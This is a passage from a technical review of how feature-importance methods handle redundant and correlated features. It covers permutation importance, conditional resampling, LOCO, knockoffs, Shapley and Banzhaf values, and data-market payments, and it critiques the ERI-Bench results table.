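The two results are therefore compatible, and the forests in the second simulation may even have inflated the near-copies' scores somewhat. Under the formula, an independent feature scores about 2.7 times as much as a near-copy, so moderate inflation would not have changed the order. The forests' scores followed the formula in the simulations, but Gregorutti and colleagues had no proof that they must, because the convergence results available at the time assumed independent predictors.

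Whether inflated scores make the error larger or smaller also depends on the reading of the redundancy axiom. If x1 and x2 were exact copies, the vanishing reading would require both to score zero, so the forests' inflated scores would be further off than the true function's. Under drop-and-compare, the true function's score for each copy is only a quarter of the required value, as in the running example, so inflation would bring the forest closer to satisfying the axiom. The experimenter therefore has to choose a reading before a simulation can measure how far permutation importance fails redundancy collapse.

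### The ERI-Bench results

Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark, ERI-Bench, measures how far a method departs from their axiom. It computes the method's "redundancy drift", which is the distance between the two sets of scores that should match under the drop-and-compare reading, averaged over a range of redundancy levels. A drift of 0 means perfect consistency. A reliability index, 1/(1 + drift), converts the drift to a scale from 0 to 1.

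The experiments cover recordings of brain activity (EEG), recognition of human activities from phone sensors, and electricity load in five Norwegian zones. The models are small neural networks, with a recurrent network for the load data. The comparison includes permutation importance, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference in output from a baseline back through the network. It also includes the researchers' own score, MCIR, which credits a feature only for information that its correlated neighbours lack.

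| Method | EEG | Activity recognition | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.9665 | 0.9978 | 0.9987 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9709 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.9722 | 0.9971 | 0.9991 |
| SHAP | 0.9143 | 0.7647 | 0.9771 |
| Random scores | 7.0906 | 31.7898 | 5.6486 |
| MCIR | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

Permutation importance has a reliability index of about 0.5 on all three datasets, which is far from perfect. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which never shuffle a column, do no better. If the figures do measure redundancy collapse, they are no evidence that permutation importance is especially bad at satisfying it.

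There is reason to doubt that redundancy drift measures the effect of duplication, because slight noise moves the scores about as much. ERI-Bench measures this noise drift by adding a little random noise to the input without changing redundancy. For permutation importance, the noise drift is 0.9964, 0.9954 and 0.9966, almost the same as the redundancy drift. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT show the same pattern.

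The definition of the drift allows such problems. Merging two features removes one input column, yet Sengupta and colleagues evaluate every method on the same trained models without retraining. A network built for 20 inputs can't accept 19, so someone must choose what to put in the missing column, and the drift depends on that choice. An appendix defines the drift differently, as the distance between the scores before and after one feature is replaced with a noisy copy of the other. Even a faultless method should drift by that definition, because if the replaced feature carried information of its own, that information is lost and the feature's importance ought to fall.

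The high drift of the random scores isn't a useful scale either. Two lists of d independent standard normal numbers are about √(2d) apart in Euclidean distance. The public version of the activity dataset has 561 features, which gives 33.5, close to the 31.8 in the table. If the random scores were drawn this way, their drift reflects the number of features and the spread of the random numbers. Doubling all the numbers would double the drift without making the explanation any more random.

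Sengupta and colleagues state in a note that MCIR's drift is zero "by construction", so its perfect record is not an experimental result. It isn't clear that their definitions imply zero drift. In the running example at α = 1, neither copy has any information that the other lacks, so MCIR should give both zero. The merged feature has no such neighbour and should score above zero, so the two sets of scores would not match. Sengupta and colleagues also describe MCIR as dependent on the model, which is hard to reconcile with a drift of exactly zero when the model changes during training.

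The same table has entries of 1.0000 for mutual information and for HSIC, another measure of statistical dependence. The note explains elsewhere that these are normalised dependence scores used as reference points, not estimates of drift, so they aren't comparable with the other rows. Reading them as drifts would wrongly put both measures level with permutation importance.

Two further entries suggest errors in the table as a whole. The table lists SHAP's drift under changes to the activity model as −0.2885, but drift is an average distance and cannot be negative. On all three datasets, the random scores also have lower drift over time than every method except MCIR, at 0.006 or less, although numbers drawn afresh at each moment should be among the least stable.

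### The duplicated sensor

A second experiment by Sengupta and colleagues is easier to interpret. They duplicated one sensor axis in an activity dataset, and permutation importance gave 0.49 to the original and 0.47 to the copy, nearly satisfying the equality reading. The result agrees with another appendix, where they name permutation importance as an example of a method that treats redundant features alike, but it fits poorly with Proposition 62.

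Near-equal scores in one trained network do not guarantee near-equal scores in others, as the models with uneven weights showed. Scores of 0.49 and 0.47 don't satisfy the vanishing reading. Checking the drop-and-compare or sum-and-compare reading would require the sensor's score before duplication, which the published comparison does not include.

Equality is also too easy to achieve for the test to separate good methods from bad. The random scores, 0.51 and 0.50, received a perfect 1.00 on the experiment's summary measure of redundancy, compared with 0.96 for permutation importance and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. HSIC also received 1.00, although its two scores, 0.58 and 0.52, were further apart than those of any other method.

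Sengupta and colleagues cite these results as evidence that MCIR "correctly merges the duplicate feature", but the table has no row for MCIR. They also say that mutual information and HSIC inflate their scores, but the table doesn't support this either, because it omits the scores before duplication.

One result in the same table does count against permutation importance in practical use. For each method, Sengupta and colleagues trained a linear model on the features it ranked highest in the Norwegian load data. The features chosen by Integrated Gradients explained 72 per cent of the variance, those chosen by SHAP 61 per cent, those chosen by permutation importance 33 per cent and randomly chosen features 10 per cent. They interpret this as a benefit of reliable explanations. But the redundancy drifts of permutation importance and Integrated Gradients differ by only 0.0006 on this data, so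 redundancy drift can't account for the gap. Dilution among correlated weather and load variables might explain it, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Do better predictors give better importances?

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen provide some evidence on whether these errors shrink as models improve, though not for permutation importance. They studied two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, in a comparison that also included three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many prediction problems. It takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts from them without further training.

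Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated data with two kinds of correlated pairs. In a redundant pair, the outcome depends on the average of the two features. In a proxy pair, the outcome depends on only one feature, and the other is correlated with that feature. The correlation within each pair is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They generated 50 datasets for each of 48 combinations of correlation, sample size, number of features and type of outcome, and compared the estimated importances with the true ones. They estimated importance by refitting on single features, by LOCO and, in the smaller tables, by SAGE.

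The foundation models were usually as good as the boosted trees at recovering the true importances, and often better. The main exception was when features were strongly correlated. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used LOCO to select the features that add information to all the others, telling it how many to select. The data had 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made up entirely of interactions between features. On average, 75 per cent of the features selected using the boosted trees were correct, compared with about 67 per cent for TabPFN-3 and 57 per cent for TabICLv2. Yet the foundation models predicted this type of outcome better. Averaged over all sample sizes, feature counts and correlations, their excess error was 22 and 27 per cent of the outcome's variance, against 40 to 55 per cent for the boosted trees.

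This result comes from a single cell of a large grid, and the computation required limited how thoroughly Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could tune each model. It still shows that better prediction does not necessarily bring better importances when features are strongly correlated. There is even less reason to expect better prediction to improve permutation importance, because a model's accuracy on real rows is weak evidence of how it predicts on shuffled ones.

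A perfect model would not remove the dilution either. In the linear version of this design, the true function gives each member of a redundant pair a permutation score of 0.5 and an unpaired signal a score of 2. For near-copies, this fourfold gap is the same as in the running example.

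## Do conditional resampling and refitting make the importances collapse?

Conditional resampling and LOCO, which refits the model without the feature, avoid the impossible rows that shuffling creates. Under both methods, the scores of two features fall to zero together as one becomes a copy of the other. This satisfies the equality and vanishing readings of the axiom, but a quantity that every prediction depends on can end up with no credit.

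### Shuffling within groups of similar rows

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) keeps Breiman's shuffle but applies it only within groups of similar rows. Its procedure for a feature X_j is as follows.

1. Choose the features to condition on. In their simulations, these were all the features whose correlation with X_j was at least 0.2.
2. For each tree, record the accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
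3. Collect every cutpoint at which the tree splits one of the chosen features, and extend each cut through the whole feature space. Together the cuts form a grid.
4. Shuffle X_j only among rows in the same cell of the grid, and record the accuracy again.
5. Average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

The rows in a cell are similar but not identical, so the conditioning is incomplete. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies and the model is x1 + x2. If the grid cuts X2 only at zero, a row with a value of 2 can receive any positive value, and each copy still scores 0.73. With cuts at the quartiles, each scores 0.28. Shuffling within a cell also still creates impossible rows, so the score still depends on how the formula is written, though less than before.

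Strobl and colleagues tested shuffling within a grid in a simulation with 12 features, the first four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. X1 and X2 had coefficients of 5, and the uncorrelated X5 and X6 had coefficients of −5. Over 500 runs, ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features, whereas shuffling within the grid gave X1 and X2 almost the same scores as X5 and X6. Strobl and colleagues count this as a success because they judge the scores by the coefficients. But exact conditioning would have lowered X1's score much further. The other three correlated features predict X1 with a residual variance of 0.13, so under the true function X1 should score only about 13 per cent as much as X5.

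Nicodemus and colleagues (2010) tested conditional scores in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. When the forest could choose among three or eight features at each split, strong uncorrelated features scored higher than strong correlated ones. The scores also varied a lot, which they tentatively attributed to larger trees. Larger trees would also explain why the correlated features scored lower, since more cuts make a finer grid.

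A grid can also be too fine. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, point out that a row alone in its cell has nothing to swap with. If most rows are alone, every score approaches zero whether or not the features are redundant. Their revised algorithm selects the conditioning features separately for each tree, using a test of association with a threshold s. At s = 1 it conditions on nothing and gives ordinary permutation importance, and at s = 0 it conditions on every other feature in the tree. The older software used 0.2 by default, which lets most unrelated features into the conditioning set. Debeer and Strobl recommend 0.95, and in their simulations, thresholds below 0.8 shrank the scores without changing their pattern.

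The older software also tested continuous features only for linear association, so it could miss redundant features. If one column contains x and another x², the second is entirely redundant, but the two are uncorrelated when x is spread evenly around zero. The older software therefore usually failed to condition on x, while the revised test almost always detects the link.

### Sampling from a model of the feature

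An analyst can avoid a grid by modelling the feature. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, study a method that regresses X_j on the other features, shuffles the residuals across rows, and adds them back to the fitted values. In the running example at α = 0.9, the replacement for X1 in a row with X2 = 2 is 1.8 plus the residual from another row.

They prove that the draws approach the right distribution if the regression is consistent and the residual is independent of the other features. Jointly normal data meet the second condition, but the pregnancy column from earlier does not. A man's fitted value is zero, so adding a woman's residual would give him a nonzero value for pregnancy.

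Knockoffs are a stricter kind of replacement. A knockoff is a synthetic counterpart of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. In the running example, the knockoff of X1 therefore has correlation α with X2, as X1 does, and the two knockoffs have correlation α with each other. Conditional predictive impact, which Watson and Wright proposed in 2021, replaces one feature with its knockoff and measures the rise in the fitted model's loss.

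Ideally, a knockoff would be uncorrelated with its original. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for two features with correlation α, this is possible only up to α = 0.5. Let the correlation between a feature and its knockoff be 1 − s. The difference X1 − X2 has variance 2(1 − α), and so does the difference between the two knockoffs. The covariance of these differences is 2(1 − α) − 2s, which cannot be lower than −2(1 − α), so s is at most 2(1 − α). When α is above 0.5, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is therefore at least 2α − 1, which is 0.8 when α is 0.9.

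Liang and colleagues tested the consequences on the ten-feature linear function of Hooker and Mentch, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. With a correctly specified linear model, conditional predictive impact ranked x1 and x2 level with x3 when the correlation between x1 and x2 was below 0.5, but too low when it was 0.5 or higher. With a random forest, it ranked them too high below 0.5 and too low above 0.5. Under the formula, when the correlation is 0.9, x1 scores about a fifth as much as x3, although their coefficients are equal. That is less than x7, which has half the coefficient and scores a quarter as much as x3.

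In a second version of the simulation, x1 had no effect on the outcome. Conditional predictive impact ranked it correctly at every correlation, whereas the forest's permutation importance ranked it too high at correlations of 0.5 and above. But the ranking of x2, which did have an effect, still fell.

Liang and colleagues describe the correlation between a feature and its knockoff as a failure of the construction, but a better construction probably could not avoid it. If X1 and X2 are nearly the same, a replacement for X1 that stays close to X2 must also stay close to X1. Even an exact conditional draw has a correlation of α² with the original, or 0.81 at α = 0.9. The resulting fall in importance is an error if scores are meant to follow the coefficients, but the vanishing reading of the axiom requires it.

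### What the running example gives

X1 equals αX2 + U, where U is the part of X1 that X2 can't predict and has variance 1 − α². A conditional draw keeps αX2 and replaces U with an independent copy, U′. The error becomes U − U′ + ε, so the loss rises from 1 to 1 + 2(1 − α²), and X1's importance is 2(1 − α²).

For LOCO, the best model without X1 predicts (1 + α)X2. Its error is U + ε, so the score is 1 − α². This is half the conditional resampling score because refitting removes U, while resampling replaces it with a wrong value. Replacing X1 with a knockoff gives a score of 2s, which is 2 up to α = 0.5 and 4(1 − α) above it.

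By symmetry, X2 gets the same scores. The last column shows how much the loss rises if the analyst removes both features and predicts the average outcome.

| α | Shuffling | Conditional draw | Knockoff | LOCO | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

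The factor of two between conditional resampling and LOCO also holds beyond this example. Hooker and Mentch derived both scores for linear models. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove the same relation whenever the model is the best possible predictor under squared loss. They use it to argue that the two scores are comparable even though only LOCO retrains the model. The relation holds for the ideal scores, but scores computed from an actual fitted model can depart from it.

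Conditional resampling also removes most of the dependence on the formula. For the family f_c, which has weights 1 + c and 1 − c, the conditional score of X1 is 2(1 + c)(1 − α²). At α = 0.999, weights of 1.7 and 0.3 now give scores of 0.007 and 0.001. At α = 0.9999, the model 11x1 − 9x2 gives X1 a score of 0.004 instead of 242. When the features are exact copies, the conditional draw returns the original value, so both scores are zero for any model and any loss.

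LOCO gives exactly zero only if the learner can make full use of the remaining copy, and a penalty on the weights can prevent that. Suppose a ridge regression adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the expected loss. One weight near 2 incurs a larger penalty than two weights near 1, so ridge shrinks the model with a single copy further from the truth, and LOCO gives each exact copy a score of 0.02.

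### Estimating scores that are close to zero

A small error in the conditional model matters most when the features are nearly redundant. Suppose the fitted regression of X1 on X2 misses the true one by an error of variance 0.02. Adding shuffled residuals then raises the score by 0.04. At α = 0 the score rises only from 2 to 2.04, but at α = 0.99 it doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. Overfitting the regression has the opposite effect. The residuals are too small, so the replacements stay too close to the originals and the scores collapse even for features that aren't redundant.

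Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that when a feature adds nothing to the others, its conditional score goes to zero if either the model has learned to ignore the feature or the sampler is accurate. They call this double robustness. Every term in their error formula contains the difference between the model's predictions on ideal and actual draws, and either condition removes that difference. LOCO lacks this property, because the errors of two separately trained models have to cancel. In linear settings, the conditional score's bias shrinks quadratically, while LOCO's shrinks only linearly.

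For near-copies, though, it may be unwise to rely on the model to ignore the redundant feature. A fitted model can give two near-copies sizeable weights of opposite sign even when neither is related to the outcome, as in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues. The analyst then has to rely on the sampler, which must be most precise when features are near-copies.

Both approaches need more computation than shuffling. On the activity-recognition data, LOCO would require retraining the full model 561 times. Conditional sampling also needs a model for each feature, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect the relations among features to be simpler than their relation to the outcome, so a lasso may be enough. These models can also learn from unlabeled rows, which helps when labels are expensive.

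Even with perfect models, small scores take a lot of data to detect. In the running example, the LOCO score reaches twice its standard error with about 90 test rows at α = 0.9, 810 at α = 0.99 and 8,000 at α = 0.999. A study with 500 test rows and two features correlated at 0.99 could easily find neither significant, although together they explain 80 per cent of the outcome's variance.

Testing is also awkward because, when a feature adds nothing, the losses with and without it are the same on almost every row. Their difference then has hardly any variance, and the usual normal approximation fails. LOCO-W, a variant of LOCO by Williamson and colleagues, avoids this by splitting the data further between the two models, but its score is much noisier. If each model's loss came from its own test rows, the 810 rows needed at α = 0.99 would become about 41,000 for each model.

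Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose an estimator called Sobol-CPI as an alternative to refitting. CPI stands for conditional permutation importance, and "Sobol" refers to the total Sobol index, another name for the ideal LOCO score. For each row, the estimator draws K conditional replacements for the feature and averages the model's K predictions, which approximates the best prediction without the feature. It then multiplies the rise in loss by K/(K + 1). In the running example, the averaged prediction raises the loss by (1 − α²)(1 + 1/K), so the corrected score is exactly 1 − α². With K = 1, the estimator is half the ordinary conditional score.

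*A Principled Approach* compared six estimators of the same quantity: Sobol-CPI with K = 1 and K = 100, LOCO, LOCO-W and two others. The data had 5,000 rows and ten normal features, with correlations of 0.6 between neighbours, 0.36 between features two places apart, and so on. The outcome was X0 + 2X1 − X4² + X7X8, and the model was gradient boosting, repeated with at least 50 random seeds. All six gave similar scores to an important feature and scores near zero to an irrelevant one. However, the features were far from redundant. The ideal score is 0.64 for X0 and 1.88 for X1, compared with 1 and 4 if the features were independent. The agreement is therefore reassuring for moderately correlated features, but it is little evidence about near-copies.

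On the daily bicycle-rental data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that the methods that refit were more variable than those that resample, and they left LOCO-W out of the full comparison because its scores varied so much. All the estimators of the LOCO quantity gave the year a score of zero, although the year ranked well above temperature when Hooker and Mentch retrained on hourly rental data. The daily table that Ewald and colleagues used has a column that counts days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If the data used by Reyero Lobo and colleagues also had that column, the zero reflects redundancy and doesn't suggest that rentals were the same in both years.

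### Two zeros for a quantity that matters

At α = 1, the merged feature scores 8 by conditional resampling, because there is nothing left to condition on, and 4 by LOCO. Each copy scores zero under both methods, so their sum is also zero. Drop-and-compare and sum-and-compare therefore both fail. They fail by a wider margin than under permutation importance, which gave each copy 2 out of 8.

In the weather table, Celsius and Fahrenheit both score zero under all four demand formulas. An analyst who reads the scores one at a time would conclude that temperature is irrelevant to electricity demand and delete both columns. Near-copies lead to the same mistake. At α = 0.99, an unrelated feature of variance 1 and weight 0.15 has a conditional score of 0.045, higher than that of either X1 or X2. Recomputing the scores after each deletion prevents the mistake here too, because the conditional score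 of X2 rises from 0.04 to nearly 8 after X1 is deleted.

In one scenario that Liang and colleagues simulated, the outcome depended on the average of x1 and x2, and the table contained only that merged feature. Conditional predictive impact ranked it slightly too low at correlations below 0.5, but not at the high correlations that lowered the ranks of the separate columns. Hooker and Mentch note that the joint importance of a pair, 2 + 2α in the running example, can't be recovered from any of the single-feature scores, so finding it requires removing both features together.

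An analyst could undo the shrinkage by dividing each score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman define a similar version of LOCO. In the running example, the adjusted score is 1 − α² divided by 1 − α², which is 1 for every α below 1 and undefined for exact copies. For near-copies, it is a ratio of two tiny estimates. The adjusted score is exactly half the permutation importance, so the scores no longer collapse, and each near-copy gets about a quarter of the merged feature's score, as before.

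Zero scores also make it easy to hide what a model relies on. Suppose a bank's model is 2x1, where x1 is income, and someone adds a copy of the income column to the table without changing the model. The conditional score of the original column drops from 8 to zero, although every prediction still depends on it. Duplicating the column has removed income from the explanation, which is the kind of change the redundancy axiom was meant to rule out.

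One can reply that zero correctly answers the narrower question of what a feature adds to the others. If the doctor in the example from Ewald and colleagues asks whether one more blood test is worth running, and two of the biomarkers are copies, the answer is no for each of them. These answers are consistent because each assumes that the other measurement stays. Debeer and Strobl give the example of a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If hospitals will use one of them alongside an established test, the company should ask what each adds to the established test, but if hospitals will use only a single test, it should compare how well each predicts on its own. For house prices, Reyero Lobo and colleagues similarly accept that, depending on the purpose, an analyst may or may not want to discount the number of rooms because floor area carries much of the same information.

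This reply works as a defence of the scores, provided nobody adds them up or acts on two of them at once. It is less helpful to someone who wants every useful quantity to appear somewhere in the list. Reyero Lobo and colleagues would require a feature to score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. They assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest, and suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand. Without that assumption, it can happen that no feature adds anything to the others, even when the features together predict the outcome well.

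A score of zero also doesn't show whether a feature is redundant or irrelevant. Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several thresholds, including s = 1, to see which features lose their importance as the conditioning becomes stricter. This works well for x1 + x2 at α = 0.99, because each feature's score falls from 2 to about 0.04, while an irrelevant feature's score stays at zero throughout. But if the fitted model is 2x1, X2 scores zero at every threshold, like an irrelevant feature. The analyst could tell the two apart by measuring how well X2 predicts the outcome on its own.

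## Can redundant features share or pool their credit?

A Shapley value splits the credit between two copies instead of giving both zero, because it averages over the orders in which features are added. Whichever copy is added first contributes all the information, and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit on average. This requires the calculation to treat the two as copies, which only one of the two common versions does.

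### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

A linear model f = w1x1 + w2x2 has two standard normal features, X1 and X2, with correlation α. For one row of data, the payoff v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have that row's values. The payoff is zero when S is empty.

Under marginal resampling, fixing x1 has no effect on X2, which stays at its average of zero. X1 therefore adds w1x1 whether it joins first or second, and its Shapley value is

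φ(X1) = w1x1.

Under conditional resampling, fixing x1 also moves the expected value of X2 to αx1. If X1 joins first, it adds (w1 + αw2)x1. If it joins second, it adds only w1(x1 − αx2), the part that X2 could not predict. The average of the two is

φ(X1) = w1x1 + ½α(w2x1 − w1x2).

At α = 1, both features equal some x, and the formula gives each of them ½(w1 + w2)x. The weights then affect the credit only through their sum, even if one of them is zero.

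Suppose a day in the weather table is 10 °C colder than average, so predicted demand is 90 units above average. The Shapley values of the two columns are as follows.

| Demand formula | Celsius, marginal | Fahrenheit, marginal | Each column, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 − 9C | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 660 − 5F | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 580 − 4.5C − 2.5F | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 340 − 18C + 5F | 180 | −90 | 45 |

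The same contrast appears for near-copies. At α = 0.9999, the model 11x1 − 9x2 predicts 2 when both features are 1. The marginal values are 11 and −9, while the conditional values are both about 1.

Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so in this two-feature model both versions satisfy the sum-and-compare reading of the redundancy axiom. The conditional version also satisfies equality, but the marginal version does so only if the weights are equal. The global version with conditional resampling behaves like the conditional version. In the running example it gives each feature 1 + α, which rises from 1 for unrelated features to 2 for copies. The merged feature gets 4.

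If redundant features share credit, the vanishing reading fails, because it requires them to get none. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates this with a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome is X3 plus noise. Once X3 is known, the other two features add nothing. Yet if every noise term has variance 1, X1 gets a Shapley value of 1/3, X2 gets 5/6 and X3 gets 11/6 (own calculation from the example's definitions). Shapley values are therefore a poor guide for selecting a small set of features. Suppose an outcome is 2X + 1.2W plus noise, where X and W are independent with variance 1, and the data include two copies of X. Each copy has a Shapley value of 2, and W has 1.44. An analyst who picks the two features with the highest values would choose both copies and explain a variance of 4, while one copy and W would explain 5.44.

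Sharing credit helps if the aim is to find every feature that might matter. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. When they trained a lasso, ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, made the marginal values more useful too. An analyst can therefore share credit through either the explanation or the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) draws a similar parallel between choosing a penalty and choosing how to handle absent features.

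Sharing credit through the explanation takes more computation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that an exact calculation with d features needs 2^d conditional distributions, which is over a million for 20 features. Analysts can sample the feature orders, but Chen and colleagues found in a small simulation that the sampled values converge more slowly as the correlation rises.

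### Is Proposition 60 right?

Sengupta and colleagues claim in Proposition 60 that exact Shapley values violate redundancy collapse in general. Their example is a model with an interaction,

f(x_i, x_j) = h(x_i) + h(x_j) + λx_i x_j,

where h is a smooth function and the payoffs are conditional expectations. They argue that X_i given X_j can have a different distribution from X_j given X_i, and that the interaction turns this into a gap between the two Shapley values that need not vanish as α approaches 1.

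For normal features the gap does vanish. With only two features, subtracting one Shapley value from the other leaves

φ(X_i) − φ(X_j) = v({X_i}) − v({X_j}).

If either feature equals x, the other is normal with mean αx and variance 1 − α². Both payoffs are therefore values of a single function,

g(x) = h(x) + E[h(αx + √(1 − α²) Z)] + λαx²,

evaluated at x_i for one feature and at x_j for the other. As α approaches 1, x_i and x_j come together, and so do g(x_i) and g(x_j). The interaction term's contribution to the gap has a standard deviation of 2λα√(1 − α²), which is 0.28λ at α = 0.99 and 0.09λ at α = 0.999. The variance of the whole gap also goes to zero, as long as h doesn't grow extremely fast. So this example satisfies the equality reading, which is the reading that the proof uses.

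Normality isn't essential either. When a bounded, continuous model has only two features and they are near-copies, knowing either one nearly determines the other, and therefore the prediction. Their payoffs must then be close.

The proposition's conclusion is still defensible, but for different reasons. For the marginal version, Sengupta and colleagues already had a working counterexample in their preceding proposition, on DeepLIFT. They use a linear model with unequal weights and a reference input of zero, and DeepLIFT gives the copies scores of w1x and w2x. These are also the marginal Shapley values when the features average zero, so the marginal version gives the copies unequal scores too. The conditional version fails the axiom as formally stated, which is the drop-and-compare reading. Deleting one copy's score leaves ½(w1 + w2)x, half of what the merged feature would get. Any method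 that gives copies equal scores adding up to the merged score fails in the same way, unless the merged score is zero.

### How a copy changes the other features' credit

In the examples so far, the copies' scores add up correctly because no other feature interacts with them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example with an interaction. Let Z and W be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be Y = ZW + ε. Neither Z nor W predicts anything alone, because the sign of each one's effect depends on the other. Together they explain a variance of 1, and each has a Shapley value of ½.

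Now add a proxy Q that has correlation ρ with Z. The global Shapley values become (own calculation)

φ(Z) = (3 − 2ρ²)/6, φ(Q) = ρ²/6, φ(W) = (3 + ρ²)/6.

At ρ = 1, Q is an exact copy of Z, and Z, Q and W get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of the credit. Z and Q together get 1/3, whereas Z alone got 1/2. W's share rises by 1/6, although the outcome and the best possible predictions haven't changed.

The credit changes because the extra copy changes how often W completes the combination needed to predict Y. That combination is W and at least one copy of Z, and whichever feature completes it gets the credit. W completes it in one of the two possible orders without the extra copy, and in four of six with it, because W then only has to come after at least one of the two copies. If the table contained nine identical columns for Z, W would get 0.9 and the nine columns together would get 0.1.

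Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas for a feature B, its copy C and one other feature A. Before the copy is added, B's value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after A. With the copy, B and C together get two thirds of the first amount and one third of the second. Their joint credit therefore changes by

⅙ × (what B adds alone − what B adds after A).

In the example with Z and W, this is ⅙ × (0 − 1). It is zero if B adds the same amount whether or not A is known, as in a linear model with independent features. If A partly duplicates B, the difference is positive, so the copy increases the joint credit.

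*What makes you unique?* (2021) studies a score of this last kind. It uses Shapley values, with entropy as the payoff, to measure how much each variable, such as an email address or a phone number, helps to single out a record in a database. Under its formulas, duplicating one of two variables raises that variable's total credit, summed over both copies, by a sixth of the mutual information between the two original variables, and lowers the other variable's credit by the same amount (own calculation).

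Sengupta and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues for the claim that SHAP inflates the scores of duplicated features. The formulas don't support that claim in general, since a copy can raise or lower the pair's total. Kumar and colleagues object instead that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of which columns count as features. They imagine two fairness audits of the same model, where one column is a sensitive attribute and another matches it perfectly. An audit that includes both columns would report a different amount of influence from one that includes only the sensitive column.

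Marginal Shapley values can avoid this shift. If the model is ½(Z + Q)W, they assign a quarter of the prediction each to Z and Q and half to W. But this works only because the formula adds the copies together, and a formula that multiplies them can change their total credit.

### Copying data for profit

The same arithmetic affects how much people earn from selling data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) designs a market in which buyers pay for better predictions and the operator divides the payment among the sellers of the features. In its example, two sellers, A and B, have identical features, and Shapley values give each seller half. If A lists her feature twice, each of the three identical features gets a third, so A gets two thirds and B gets one third, even though A has supplied no new information.

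The paper therefore requires "robustness to replication", meaning that a seller's total payment after copying must not exceed her payment before it by more than a small tolerance. It also proves that this requirement conflicts with paying out the full amount if the market has no information about who owns which feature. In the example, symmetry and full payment give two identical features a half each and three a third each, and without ownership information the market can't adjust for one person owning two of the three.

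Its solution is to give up full payment. The algorithm multiplies each feature's Shapley value by exp(−λs), where s is the feature's total similarity to all the others. With λ = 1, A gets 1/(2e), or 0.18, if she lists the feature once, and 2/(3e²), or 0.09, if she lists it twice. Copying therefore lowers her payment, but two honest sellers with the same feature together receive only 37 per cent of the money. The penalty also does not depend on the outcome, so it would cut the payment for essential but highly correlated features, such as the noise measurement in the example by Wilming and colleagues.

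Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games with diminishing returns, in which a player adds less to a larger group than to any smaller group inside it. They prove that under Shapley values, a player who copies itself once never receives less in total in such games. The copy shifts weight towards small groups, where the player contributes most. In their example, a player adds 3 to the empty group, 2 on average to a group of one and 1 to a group of two. Before copying, these contributions have equal weight and the Shapley value is 2. Afterwards the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the player and its copy together get 7/3. In the example with Z and W, copying Z lowers its total credit because returns increase, with Z adding nothing alone but 1 once W is known.

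Han and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all subsets of the other players, weighting every subset equally. When a player is copied once, the combined Banzhaf value of the player and its copy equals the player's original value. In the example with Z and W, each copy gets ¼, so the pair keeps its ½, and both sum-and-compare and equality hold. But W's value still rises from ½ to ¾, and the values now add up to 1.25 although the features together explain only 1. Further copies shrink the combined value to (k + 1)/2^k times the original, where k is the number of extra copies. This is 75 per cent for three identical columns and about 2 per cent for ten.

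Robustness to replication is a weaker requirement than sum-and-compare because it sets only an upper limit. LOCO satisfies it by giving every copy zero credit. That may be acceptable in a market where fraud is the main concern, but someone who wants an explanation should be as concerned about lost credit as about extra credit from copying.

### Scoring copies as a group

An analyst who knows which features are copies can score them together. Grouped permutation importance shuffles whole blocks of columns, so that a row receives its X1 and X2 from the same other row. In the running example, the shuffled prediction is X1′ + X2′, where the two replacements have correlation α as in real data. The loss rises by

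2 Var(X1 + X2) = 4 + 4α.

The joint score is 4 for unrelated features, which is the sum of their separate scores, and 8 for exact copies, which is the merged feature's score. It also doesn't depend on how the formula divides the weight between the features. Every model in the family f_c, which moves weight c from one feature to the other, has a joint score of exactly 4 + 4α, because X1 − X2 is uncorrelated with X1 + X2.

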